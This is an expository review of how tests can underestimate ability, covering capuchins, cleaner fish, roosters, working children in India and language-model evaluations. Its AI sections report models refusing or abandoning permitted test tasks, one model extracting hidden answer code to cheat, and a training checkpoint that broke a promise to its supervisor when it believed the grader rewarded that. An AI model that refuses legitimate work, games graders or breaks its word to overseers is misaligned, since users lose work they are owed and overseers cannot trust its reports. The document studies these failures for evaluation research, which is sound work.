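One explanation is that people had distracted the monkeys in the original test. Another is that primates find it hard to treat the foods as a sequence because they can reach for two things at once, whereas a fish has only one mouth. Capuchins did try to grab both foods, so the experimenters added linked doors that let them reach only one at a time. The computer test removed the people, the visible food and the chance to grab with both hands together, so its success does not show which of them had been the obstacle. The result with coloured food shows that a better cue can help even without a computer.

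These results make it likely that the 2012 test missed an ability in at least some of the capuchins. They do not show that monkeys and fish solve the problem in the same way, or that capuchins would learn as quickly as cleaners if both had to rely on the colour of the plates.

### When more realism lowers the score

A cleaner fish in the wild sometimes has to choose between two residents or two visitors instead of one of each. Babb, Prétôt and colleagues (2024), in *Capuchin monkeys’ ability to choose beneficial options is inhibited by added complexity*, added such pairs to the computer task. In the simple condition, 17 capuchins chose between an ephemeral and a permanent icon on some trials and saw a single unrelated icon on the rest. In the complex condition, pairs of two ephemeral or two permanent icons replaced the single icons. Every monkey did both conditions, with at least 240 ephemeral-permanent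 pairs in each.

The monkeys chose the ephemeral icon first in 46.9% of mixed pairs in the simple condition and 33.6% in the complex one. In the last 40 mixed pairs, seven monkeys preferred the ephemeral icon in the simple condition. In the complex condition, none did, and twelve preferred the permanent icon. Doing the simple condition first gave them no lasting advantage.

The extra pairs changed how much food each icon brought on average. Two permanent icons always yielded two pellets, while two ephemeral icons yielded only one, because the second disappeared. Each complex session had 20 mixed pairs and 10 of each other kind. Suppose a monkey picks at random in the mixed pairs. The trials in which it starts with an ephemeral icon then bring an average of

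(10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 20 = 1.5 pellets

and those in which it starts with a permanent icon bring (10 × 2 + 10 × 1) / 20, which is also 1.5. With mixed pairs alone, the averages are 2 and 1. A monkey that learns only the average value of each icon therefore has no reason to prefer the ephemeral one in the complex condition. Once it favours either icon in the mixed pairs, even slightly, the permanent icon has the higher average. To get the most food, the monkey has to learn what an icon is worth in each particular pair.

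The complex condition is therefore closer to the natural problem but requires more learning. Cleaner fish also did worse when another team gave them a similar mixture, although some learned it. Those fish came from a reef that had recently lost many clients, so they may have had less practice than usual. Wild cleaners manage with a similar mixture, but they get far more practice than the few dozen trials a day in these experiments. Babb and colleagues suggest wild cleaners may also have cues the laboratory task lacks.

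Even the simple computer task did not reliably bring out the skill. Eight of the 17 capuchins had taken part in the computer study about five years earlier, and only one of them preferred the ephemeral icon by the end of the simple condition. Capuchins can learn to make this choice, but whether a particular monkey does seems to depend on details researchers do not yet understand.

### Roosters that stay silent in front of a mirror

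To test whether an animal recognises itself, researchers often put a mark on its body that it can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it then touches the mark. In *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror*, Hillemacher, Ocklenburg and colleagues (2023) wondered whether chickens would do better on a test based on something they do naturally. When roosters see a bird of prey, they tend to give an alarm call if they have company but stay silent if they are alone.

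The experimenters placed each rooster in one half of an arena and projected the silhouette of a flying hawk onto the ceiling three times per condition. In the main comparison, 58 roosters called an average of 0.29 times out of three when alone, 0.43 times when facing a mirror and 1.33 times when they could see another rooster. The difference between being alone and facing a mirror was not statistically reliable.

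The experimenters also tested 28 of the birds with another rooster hidden behind the mirror, to check whether smells and sounds prompted the calls. The birds made 0.39 calls on average, compared with 1.07 when the other rooster was visible, so they seemed to respond to the sight of a companion.

Eighteen roosters also took the standard mark test, in which researchers put pink powder on the feathers below the beak. The roosters failed as a group and individually. With a mirror and a visible mark, they directed 21% of their grooming and scratching at the marked area, compared with 16% to 17% in the control conditions. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

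Hillemacher and colleagues conclude that roosters distinguish their reflection from another bird and may recognise themselves. But they concede that a rooster may have failed to warn its reflection because it saw a strange bird that copied every movement. It might also have mistaken the reflection for an unfamiliar rival, since roosters tend not to warn unrelated competitors. A rooster should stay silent in front of a mirror whether it recognises itself or is merely puzzled by what it sees.

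Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, reject the idea that the reflection looks like an odd stranger, arguing that the birds show strong signs of knowing that no other individual is there. Güntürkün also co-authored the rooster study. The review describes pigeons that can tell live video of themselves from a recording, and whose responses change with the delay between their movements and the picture, so birds can evidently notice that an image moves when they do. But a bird could notice this and find the image strange without understanding that it shows its own body, so the roosters' silence remains ambiguous. Testing roosters with delayed video of themselves would help. If they also stayed silent when the image did not move in time with them, their silence would not depend on recognising their own movements.

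Failing the mark test is also weak evidence that an animal or person lacks self-recognition. In one study, only 2 of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years passed, compared with 60% to 85% of Western middle-class children at 20 months. It is hard to believe that almost all the Kenyan children couldn't recognise themselves. Macaques have passed after training with mirrors, but the training may have created the ability rather than revealed it. The alarm-call test shows that roosters treat a mirror differently from a visible companion, which the mark test had missed. But the two tests measure different things, so this result doesn't show that roosters would pass a fairer version of the mark test.

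### Arithmetic in markets and in school

Experiments on people can come closer to holding the skill constant, because an experimenter can present the same calculation as a purchase or as a school exercise. In *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with children in Kolkata and Delhi, some of whom worked in markets.

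Researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of two goods from 400 working children in Delhi. A child might have to work out the price of 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, add the amounts to get 37 rupees, and give change from a 200-rupee note. Between 96% and 99% of the children got each of three such transactions right by their second try, without writing anything down. Yet only 15% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit in a written school test.

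Subtraction allows a closer comparison than long division, which the sales did not require. About half of the working children passed the written subtraction items, although nearly all could give correct change. Reading was not the main problem, since in Kolkata 43% solved subtraction problems that an interviewer read out, compared with 54% who passed the written items.

Children from nearby schools who did not sell goods showed the opposite pattern. Of 200 such children in Delhi, 56% passed the written division. In a pretend market, only 51% to 69% worked out each bill correctly, even with pen, paper and unlimited time. In a later version with a time limit and no writing, only 10% gave the correct change.

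The researchers then wrote a word problem that should have felt familiar to both groups, about a boy who takes 200 rupees to the market and buys two vegetables. On the first attempt, 36% of the working children and 1% of the schoolchildren solved it. But the children were not allowed to write, which put the schoolchildren at a disadvantage because they could often do the arithmetic, but not in their heads. When they had pen and paper, the schoolchildren solved 96% of hypothetical market transactions, compared with 76% for the working children.

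Several experiments tested other explanations for the gap:

- Paying working children for correct answers made no detectable difference to their performance, and neither did offering schoolchildren tokens for gifts.
- Encouraging working children, or starting with market problems to put them at ease, did not improve their scores on abstract subtraction.
- Mentioning concrete goods in a spoken problem helped working children only a little. They solved 72% of such problems and 64% of abstract ones with the same numbers.
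- Schoolchildren did slightly worse with concrete goods, at 73% compared with 78%.

Banerjee and colleagues think the format of a question affects which method a child uses. In the market, many working children break a calculation into easier parts, for example treating 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus another 43. When they hear an abstract problem, more than half use pen and paper to try a school procedure they have not mastered. Schoolchildren depend on written procedures that are too slow for a market, and some turn 24 × 8 into a long addition.

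If this is right, a low score on the school test underestimates how well working children can calculate but correctly shows that they have not mastered the written method. Researchers did not assign the children to markets or schools, and the schoolchildren were about a grade ahead, so comparing the groups does not isolate the effect of working. The differences within each group are stronger evidence that the score depends on the format.

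### Training text as a language model's habitat

A language model's training rewards some skills more than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) propose studying a model as a biologist might study an animal, by asking what problem shaped it. For the models they tested, the main problem was predicting the next word of internet text, a task known as autoregression. The researchers predicted that models would do better when the task is common or the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even if a fixed rule determines the answer and its likelihood should not matter.

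"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, though neither is harder to reverse. GPT-4 correctly decoded an ordinary sentence with a shift of 13, but when the same sentence had a shift of 12, it wrongly answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when the figures were 7/5 and 31.

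GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51% of cipher messages with likely answers and 13% of those with unlikely ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

A model that has decoded half of an ordinary sentence can guess the rest, so its higher score on likely messages may overstate how well it can apply the rule. Unlikely messages take away this help, which makes them a more accurate test. The gap between common and rare tasks is different, because a model that handles a shift of 13 but not 12 has learned a method that it cannot yet apply more widely.

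McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model did about as well on the rare versions of the original tasks as on the common ones. However, its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also did worse on rare tasks than on common ones when the problems were harder, such as when it had to sort words that all began with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order.

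The model o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a rarer task, with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens on the rarer task. A tester who set a strict token limit might have recorded a failure there.

Both studies tested models that companies have long since replaced, so the scores do not show what current systems can do. The approach still applies, but next-word prediction is no longer the only problem that shapes a model. McCoy and colleagues point out that o1 was also trained to reason, which would lead one to expect its improvement on rare tasks.

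### Choosing which situations to test

A tester should first decide which claim the score has to support. A test of whether children who work in markets can calculate should include sales, while a test of whether they are ready for algebra also needs written problems. A child can pass one and fail the other, and averaging the two scores would hide that difference, which is the most useful result. Brunswik's representative design helps when the claim covers a wide range of situations, because it requires the tester to list those situations and sample from them.

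Testing each species with a task designed for it makes scores harder to compare, since a species may do better only because its version is easier. Prétôt and colleagues dealt with this by giving the redesigned tasks to the fish as well as the capuchins. The fish did not improve, so the new versions do not seem to have been easier for everyone. Researchers can do the same with people by giving both groups the market problems and the school problems, and letting both use pen and paper.

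As with auxiliary demands, it helps to change one feature of the situation at a time. When a natural version contains extra choices, as in the experiment by Babb and colleagues, the tester should calculate how well simple strategies would score before concluding from a low score that the animal lacks the skill. Similarly, testers of language models can vary how common the task is and how likely the answer is while keeping the rule the same. If the score rises only when the answer is easy to guess, the tester has found a shortcut rather than a better way to bring out the skill.

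## AI models that refuse, give up or misread the situation

A language model can also fail because it never makes a full attempt at the task. It may refuse, do the first half and suggest that somebody else finish, or ask a question and wait for an answer that will not come. Training gives a model dispositions, or stable tendencies to respond in certain ways, and developers shape many of them to suit their customers. An assistant that asks before it deletes a file, or declines to write malicious code, is behaving as its developer intended, but the same habits lower its score in a test that runs without a human and counts only finished work. A tester might call a person who did not make a full attempt unmotivated. The word can also describe a model without implying that it wants anything, if it means that the model's dispositions lead it away from the highest score it could reach, and on Harding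 and Sharadin's account such a model has not tried.

### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published example guidelines for dealing with such failures. The aim was to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without requiring the tester to do all of that work. People who steal a model can fine-tune it, and users of a popular model will try many prompts, so a score for the model as it stands may understate the danger.

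Under these guidelines, the tester first trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it a good scaffold, the software that supplies tools and manages repeated steps. The tester then reads the failed attempts and sorts the failures into three kinds. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks, so it is weak evidence about capability. A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn what it lacks. A trade-off is easy to fix for one task, but the fix may make the model perform worse on others.

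| Kind | Examples | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Refusing on ethical grounds; doing part of the task and handing back the rest; waiting for a human's approval; submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix it wherever it appears, including in the final test |
| Real failure | Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept; forgetting the goal; struggling to use information from earlier in the task | Try to fix it on practice tasks, but let it stand in the final test |
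| Trade-off | Checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out; abandoning each approach too soon | Either fix it in the final test too, or make a reasonable attempt on practice tasks and let the remaining cases stand |

Testers use separate practice tasks so that they do not tailor the model to the final test. They keep practising until they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with either every major type of failure or the five most important ones. If a spurious failure still occurs in the final test, they may correct it and start again, patch it and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success. The last option is generous because it credits a model that refused with a task nobody has seen it do. It makes some sense when missing a dangerous ability would be worse than overstating one, but for other purposes a rerun is better evidence.

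METR also suggests treating a failure as spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and if it happens repeatedly in the same direction. Some models, for example, assume that a hard task must contain a mistake, or that a human is doing part of the work. If a model always stops far too early, a reminder might correct this. But if it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how much of its budget an approach will use, METR counts this as a real failure. Failures caused by software bugs are always spurious, and so are those caused by ambiguous instructions if the model loses points for a reasonable interpretation.

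METR described these recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected. In *Resources*, a page published with the guidelines, METR warned that sorting failures wrongly could make the estimate too low or too high. Testers who want a particular result could also abuse the rules. METR therefore treats it as a warning sign if the score drops noticeably after testers exclude or repeat attempts, since correcting spurious failures should not make a model look less able.

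### Refusals and early stopping in cybersecurity tests

Such failures can affect a large share of a test. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, each tried each of 71 tasks ten times. Each task was to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. If a model wrote a message without using a tool, the scaffold automatically told it to carry on.

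One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its runs. Nearly all its messages in those runs were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually entered into the tool for submitting flags. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had not attempted.

The effect of refusals on a score depends on how they are spread. The institute counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves any task in 40% of the attempts in which it tries, and refuses 30% of the time. If the refusals are random, its chance of solving a given task at least once is

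1 − (1 − 0.7 × 0.4)^10 ≈ 96%

compared with 99% if it never refused. But if it always refuses the same 30% of tasks, it cannot score more than 70%, however many attempts it gets. A single refusal rate for the whole test does not distinguish these cases, so testers should report refusals for each task.

Three other models started some tasks but later gave up. They declared the task impossible, asked for more information, or wrote instructions for a user who was not there. One ended with "Thank you for your participation, and goodbye!" In a sample of attempts that the researchers scanned in more detail, the newest model from each of the two developers almost never gave up in these ways. However, 31% of the transcripts from one of those two models contained a warning about its developer's usage policy.

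Giving up is harder to interpret than refusing at the start. An attempt ended as soon as the model found the flag, so models gave up mostly on tasks they had not solved. A model that stops may have had more to try, or it may have run out of ideas, in which case telling it to continue will not help. UK AISI's researchers acknowledge that their data do not show which problems a different prompt or scaffold would fix. To find out, a tester has to make those changes and run the tasks again. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, find and fix egregious failures, and report changes that did not help so that colleagues do not repeat the work.

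### How METR handles failures now

METR still tries to fix spurious failures on practice tasks. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in 2026, staff choose a scaffold and make adjustments on a small set of tasks before moving to a larger one. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating and for signs that it needed a larger budget. METR reports the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task it expects the model to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs.

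While testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read many failed attempts by an earlier version of the model and found that some tasks were faulty because their instructions were ambiguous or they assumed something the model did not have. Leaving out seven of these tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this correction highly biased, because reviewers had looked only for undeserved failures. The same correction also raised the older GPT-5's result by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models barely changed.

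A model can also try to score well in ways the tester has forbidden. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. It did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of capability.

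Counting a cheated attempt as a failure is reasonable in a test of whether people can rely on the model, but it is weaker evidence about ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Discarding cheated attempts avoids mistaking cheating for inability, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. If so, repeating these tasks with clearer rules might recover some of the missing evidence.

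### Tips, threats and emotional appeals

A tester can offer people payment to find out whether a low score reflects a lack of effort. Many users have tried something similar with language models by adding a promise or a plea to the prompt. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested sentences such as "This is very important to my career" and reported relative improvements of 8% on one collection of tasks and 115% on another. Relative figures can exaggerate a benefit, since a score that rises from 2% to 4% has improved by 100%. Around the same time, other researchers recommended promising the model a tip for a better answer.

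Later tests gave little support for tips or threats as a general method. In 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tried both on two sets of difficult questions, one of them graduate-level science problems. Neither generally changed a model's overall score significantly. Changing the prompt raised or lowered accuracy on individual questions, but the researchers could not predict which way. Someone who tries a tip on only a few questions could therefore easily conclude that it works.

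In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues tested discouragement as well as encouragement. They gave five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than 1,300 tasks such as programming, summarising and creative writing. Before each task, they added one of ten short texts or none. One text promised a $1,000 reward for success, while another said that the task was probably too difficult and that there was "no point in trying hard". A different language model then rated the answers for quality, completeness, apparent effort and other features.

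The encouraging texts raised the models' self-reported motivation, but their effects on the answers varied by model. When they helped, they usually raised apparent effort more than overall performance. For all but one model, threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain. The discouraging texts had a more consistent effect, making answers shorter and worse across the models.

This asymmetry suggests that ordinary prompts already got most of the effort that a short appeal could produce. A text that says there is no point in trying hard is close to an instruction to do less, and a model trained to follow instructions may comply, so the result does not show that the models were discouraged. The ratings are also a less direct measure than the number of correct answers, because they include how much effort an answer seems to show. Testers would probably gain more from removing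 text that suggests the task is pointless than from offering a reward.

### Anxiety-like answers

In a study published in 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues had GPT-4 read accounts of traumatic events before it answered a questionnaire designed to measure anxiety in people. Its average score rose from about 31 to 68 on a scale from 20 to 80, and fell to about 44 when it read relaxation exercises after the accounts. The model may merely have matched the tone of what it had read, and the study did not test whether the model's abilities declined.

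Coda-Forno and colleagues had earlier gone beyond questionnaires, reporting in 2023 that GPT-3.5 gave more biased answers after a prompt that asked about anxiety. Emotional text can therefore affect what a model does as well as how it describes itself. But these were old models, and a change in bias is not the same as a general loss of ability. The evidence is a reason to keep distressing material out of the prompt unless the task requires it, but it does not justify treating a low score as a sign of anxiety.

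### Tasks that models avoid

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models how motivated they were to do each task. Higher ratings went with better answers, with a correlation of 0.33 for ratings given before the task and 0.41 for those given after. Some tasks tested the limits of what a model can do, and one, counting from one to a billion, was tedious and too long to finish. Models may rate a task low because it is difficult for them and do badly on it for the same reason, so these correlations do not show that models do worse because they dislike a task.

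A better test keeps the task the same and changes only what follows from success. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) did this by attaching an outcome that a model ranked highly to success at a writing task, but the models' preferences did not work as incentives. The paper also describes a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences showed in their donation advice and refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

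Preferences have a clearer effect when a model can choose its own task. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting a list of words or one twice as long, and then do the version they chose. The models picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting or converting Roman numerals, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

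Wang and colleagues measured the models' choices rather than the quality of their work, and choosing less work is not a failure when the instructions allow it. Still, the result matters for tests that leave the amount of work open. If a tester asks a model to find "some" errors in a long document and it stops after five, the score may reflect where the model chose to stop. The tester can remove that choice by asking the model to check every page.

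### Whether a model aims at the task or at its grader

The failures so far have mostly involved models that aim at something other than the score. Training can also make a model aim at the score itself. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automatic, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

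To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made the grader's wishes conflict with somebody else's (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). Stating the conflict in the prompt was unreliable, because a model may recognise a test and act on what it thinks the evaluator wants. One model sided with the users on the grounds that graders would reward it for doing so. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if certain claims were true.

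They made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader preferred a feature f, such as double quotation marks in computer code, while users preferred single ones. The other learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers with feature f, the measure is

grader gap = R(grader wants f, users do not) − R(users want f, grader does not)

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one whose choice is unaffected by either belief. The test needs the second party because, in early trials without one, models often inferred that everybody shared the preference described in the documents, so a change in behaviour did not show whom the model was trying to satisfy.

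The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

They then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

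| Stage of training | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late model kept its promise depended largely on what it had learned about the grader, so it was neither consistently honest nor consistently dishonest. A tester who had seen only one of the two copies would have badly misjudged how the model behaved when it held the other belief about the grader.

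To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained separate models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On one coding feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

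These checks make it likely that the method detects a real tendency to follow the grader. The evidence that this tendency grows during training is narrower, because it comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. A gap near zero would be hard to interpret, since models sometimes failed to use what they had learned from the documents.

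A model that tries to score highly on a capability test may still underperform, because it has to guess what the grader rewards. If it expects the grader to reward caution, it may leave difficult questions blank even when wrong answers carry no penalty. Test designers should therefore tell the model how answers are scored, whether partial work counts, how much budget remains, which shortcuts are forbidden and that nobody will answer its questions.

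Clear instructions may not be enough if something else in the test points to a different goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a request for a random odd number. Apparently stray text beside the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and a late version of the model answered 4, though it could obviously tell odd numbers from even ones. Before running a test, the tester should check the files and messages the model can see for accidental clues like this. The tester should also run some tasks with two different descriptions of the scoring. If the answers change, the score depends partly on the model's beliefs about what the tester wants, which matters even more if the model expects a low score to be rewarded.

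## Limits on computing, tools and training in AI tests

A model that makes a full attempt can still fail because the tester stops it too early, or because it lacks a tool or the training to use one. A token budget caps how much text the model may read and write in one run. The scaffold supplies tools and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Fine-tuning changes the model, for instance by showing it how to call tools in the right format. Results after fine-tuning are the hardest to interpret, because the training can teach a new ability as well as bring out an existing one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for distinguishing teaching from elicitation.

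### Scores as curves

If a model would solve a task after 12 million tokens but the tester stops it at 10 million, the tester records a failure. That result shows only that this attempt needed more than 10 million tokens. If the model submits a wrong answer with many tokens left, that is much better evidence that it can't do the task.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, therefore treat a score as a curve. For tasks that a model either solves or does not, the score at budget t is

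S(t) = runs that succeed within t tokens / all runs

If the curve is still rising at the largest budget B, the score there is only a minimum. The researchers estimate how fast it is rising from the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(B) − S(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here, g is the number of points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. For example, invented scores of 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million give a g of about 10 points. The researchers treat a curve as having levelled off when g is below 1 point.

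The early part of such a curve can understate how well a model would do on a small budget. People who know they have an hour plan differently from people who think they have a week, and METR (2026) points out that the same may hold for models. A model told it has 50 million tokens may spend the first 2 million exploring, so its score at that point could be lower than if it had been told it had only 2 million.

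Readers often cannot tell which point on the curve a published score represents. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including company announcements and leaderboards, and found that 42 did not state a token budget.

### Early estimates of the gains

In March 2024, METR compared how much a developer's training and a tester's own efforts raise a score. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple web service, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each. With a simple scaffold, the base version, which had learned only to predict text, solved 5%. The June 2023 version, which had been through OpenAI's post-training (the further training that makes a model follow instructions), solved 30% with the same scaffold. METR then added tools, improved the prompts and trained a second model on almost 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions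 at each step. The score rose to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

OpenAI's post-training added about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. But METR had only limited access to the model for fine-tuning and spent just a day or two on prompts for the base version, so either measured gain could be inaccurate. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, which shows that a scaffold can also hide ability.

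Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a common unit for such gains. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test are hard to compare, so they asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = C′ / C

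where C is the computing power that went into training the model, and C′ is the amount that would produce an equally good model without the added technique. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

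| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
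| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. The unit can overstate the value of a narrow technique, since a calculator helps only with arithmetic while more training tends to help with everything. The gains also can't simply be added to the scores of current models, because many of these models already reason step by step and use tools.

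Developers can make up for some training by letting a model work for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's more recent *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute to a tenth requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much computing power at the time of use to compensate. But performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period the analysis covered, so the best scores required both heavy training and large token budgets.

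### Larger budgets in 2026

METR's budget of 500,000 tokens was generous in 2024, and its scores had levelled off by then. Models of that time tended to lose track of long tasks, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on tests by the UK institute and the security company Irregular, found that models released from about November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. They solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens towards 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

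McFadyen and colleagues, who mostly work at AISI, then ran a controlled comparison outside cybersecurity. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model attempted every task ten times with the same simple scaffold. When a run's text became too long for the model to process, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs they were told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that it had been saved. A run ended early if a model kept submitting the same answer.

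The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that published tests typically use and the largest budget in the study. Where published budgets vary, the starting point is the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
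| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. The other software gains are smaller mostly because they were measured from a higher starting budget. Some published software tests already allow many millions of tokens and so capture most of the improvement, while a test that stops at 1 million misses it. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

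The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later changed its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. The higher figure applies to work that a program can check, such as code. People who ask expert questions usually have no such check, and even the lower figure may overstate the gain they would see.

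Scores on HealthBench levelled off for all six models within 16,000 tokens. On this test, models answer health questions without tools, and another language model grades the answers against criteria written by physicians. A model that writes code can run it, read the error message and fix the mistake, but on HealthBench even a model that learned its score did not learn which criteria it had missed. AISI thinks extra computing helps little where feedback is this weak. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked medical knowledge, or that the grader may have failed to recognise better answers, so the levelling off does not prove that the models had reached their limit.

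A tester can also use the same number of tokens for one long attempt or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing 5 million tokens among ten attempts raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts were about 3 points better than one at the largest budget, but one long attempt did better at most of the smaller budgets. Splitting a modest budget into many short runs can therefore underestimate a model's ability on long tasks.

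### Long tasks run out of tokens first

A fixed token budget limits long tasks more than short ones. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If, hypothetically, a one-hour task needed 1 million tokens, a cap of 2.5 million would stop the model on tasks longer than about two and a half to four hours, however able it was. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

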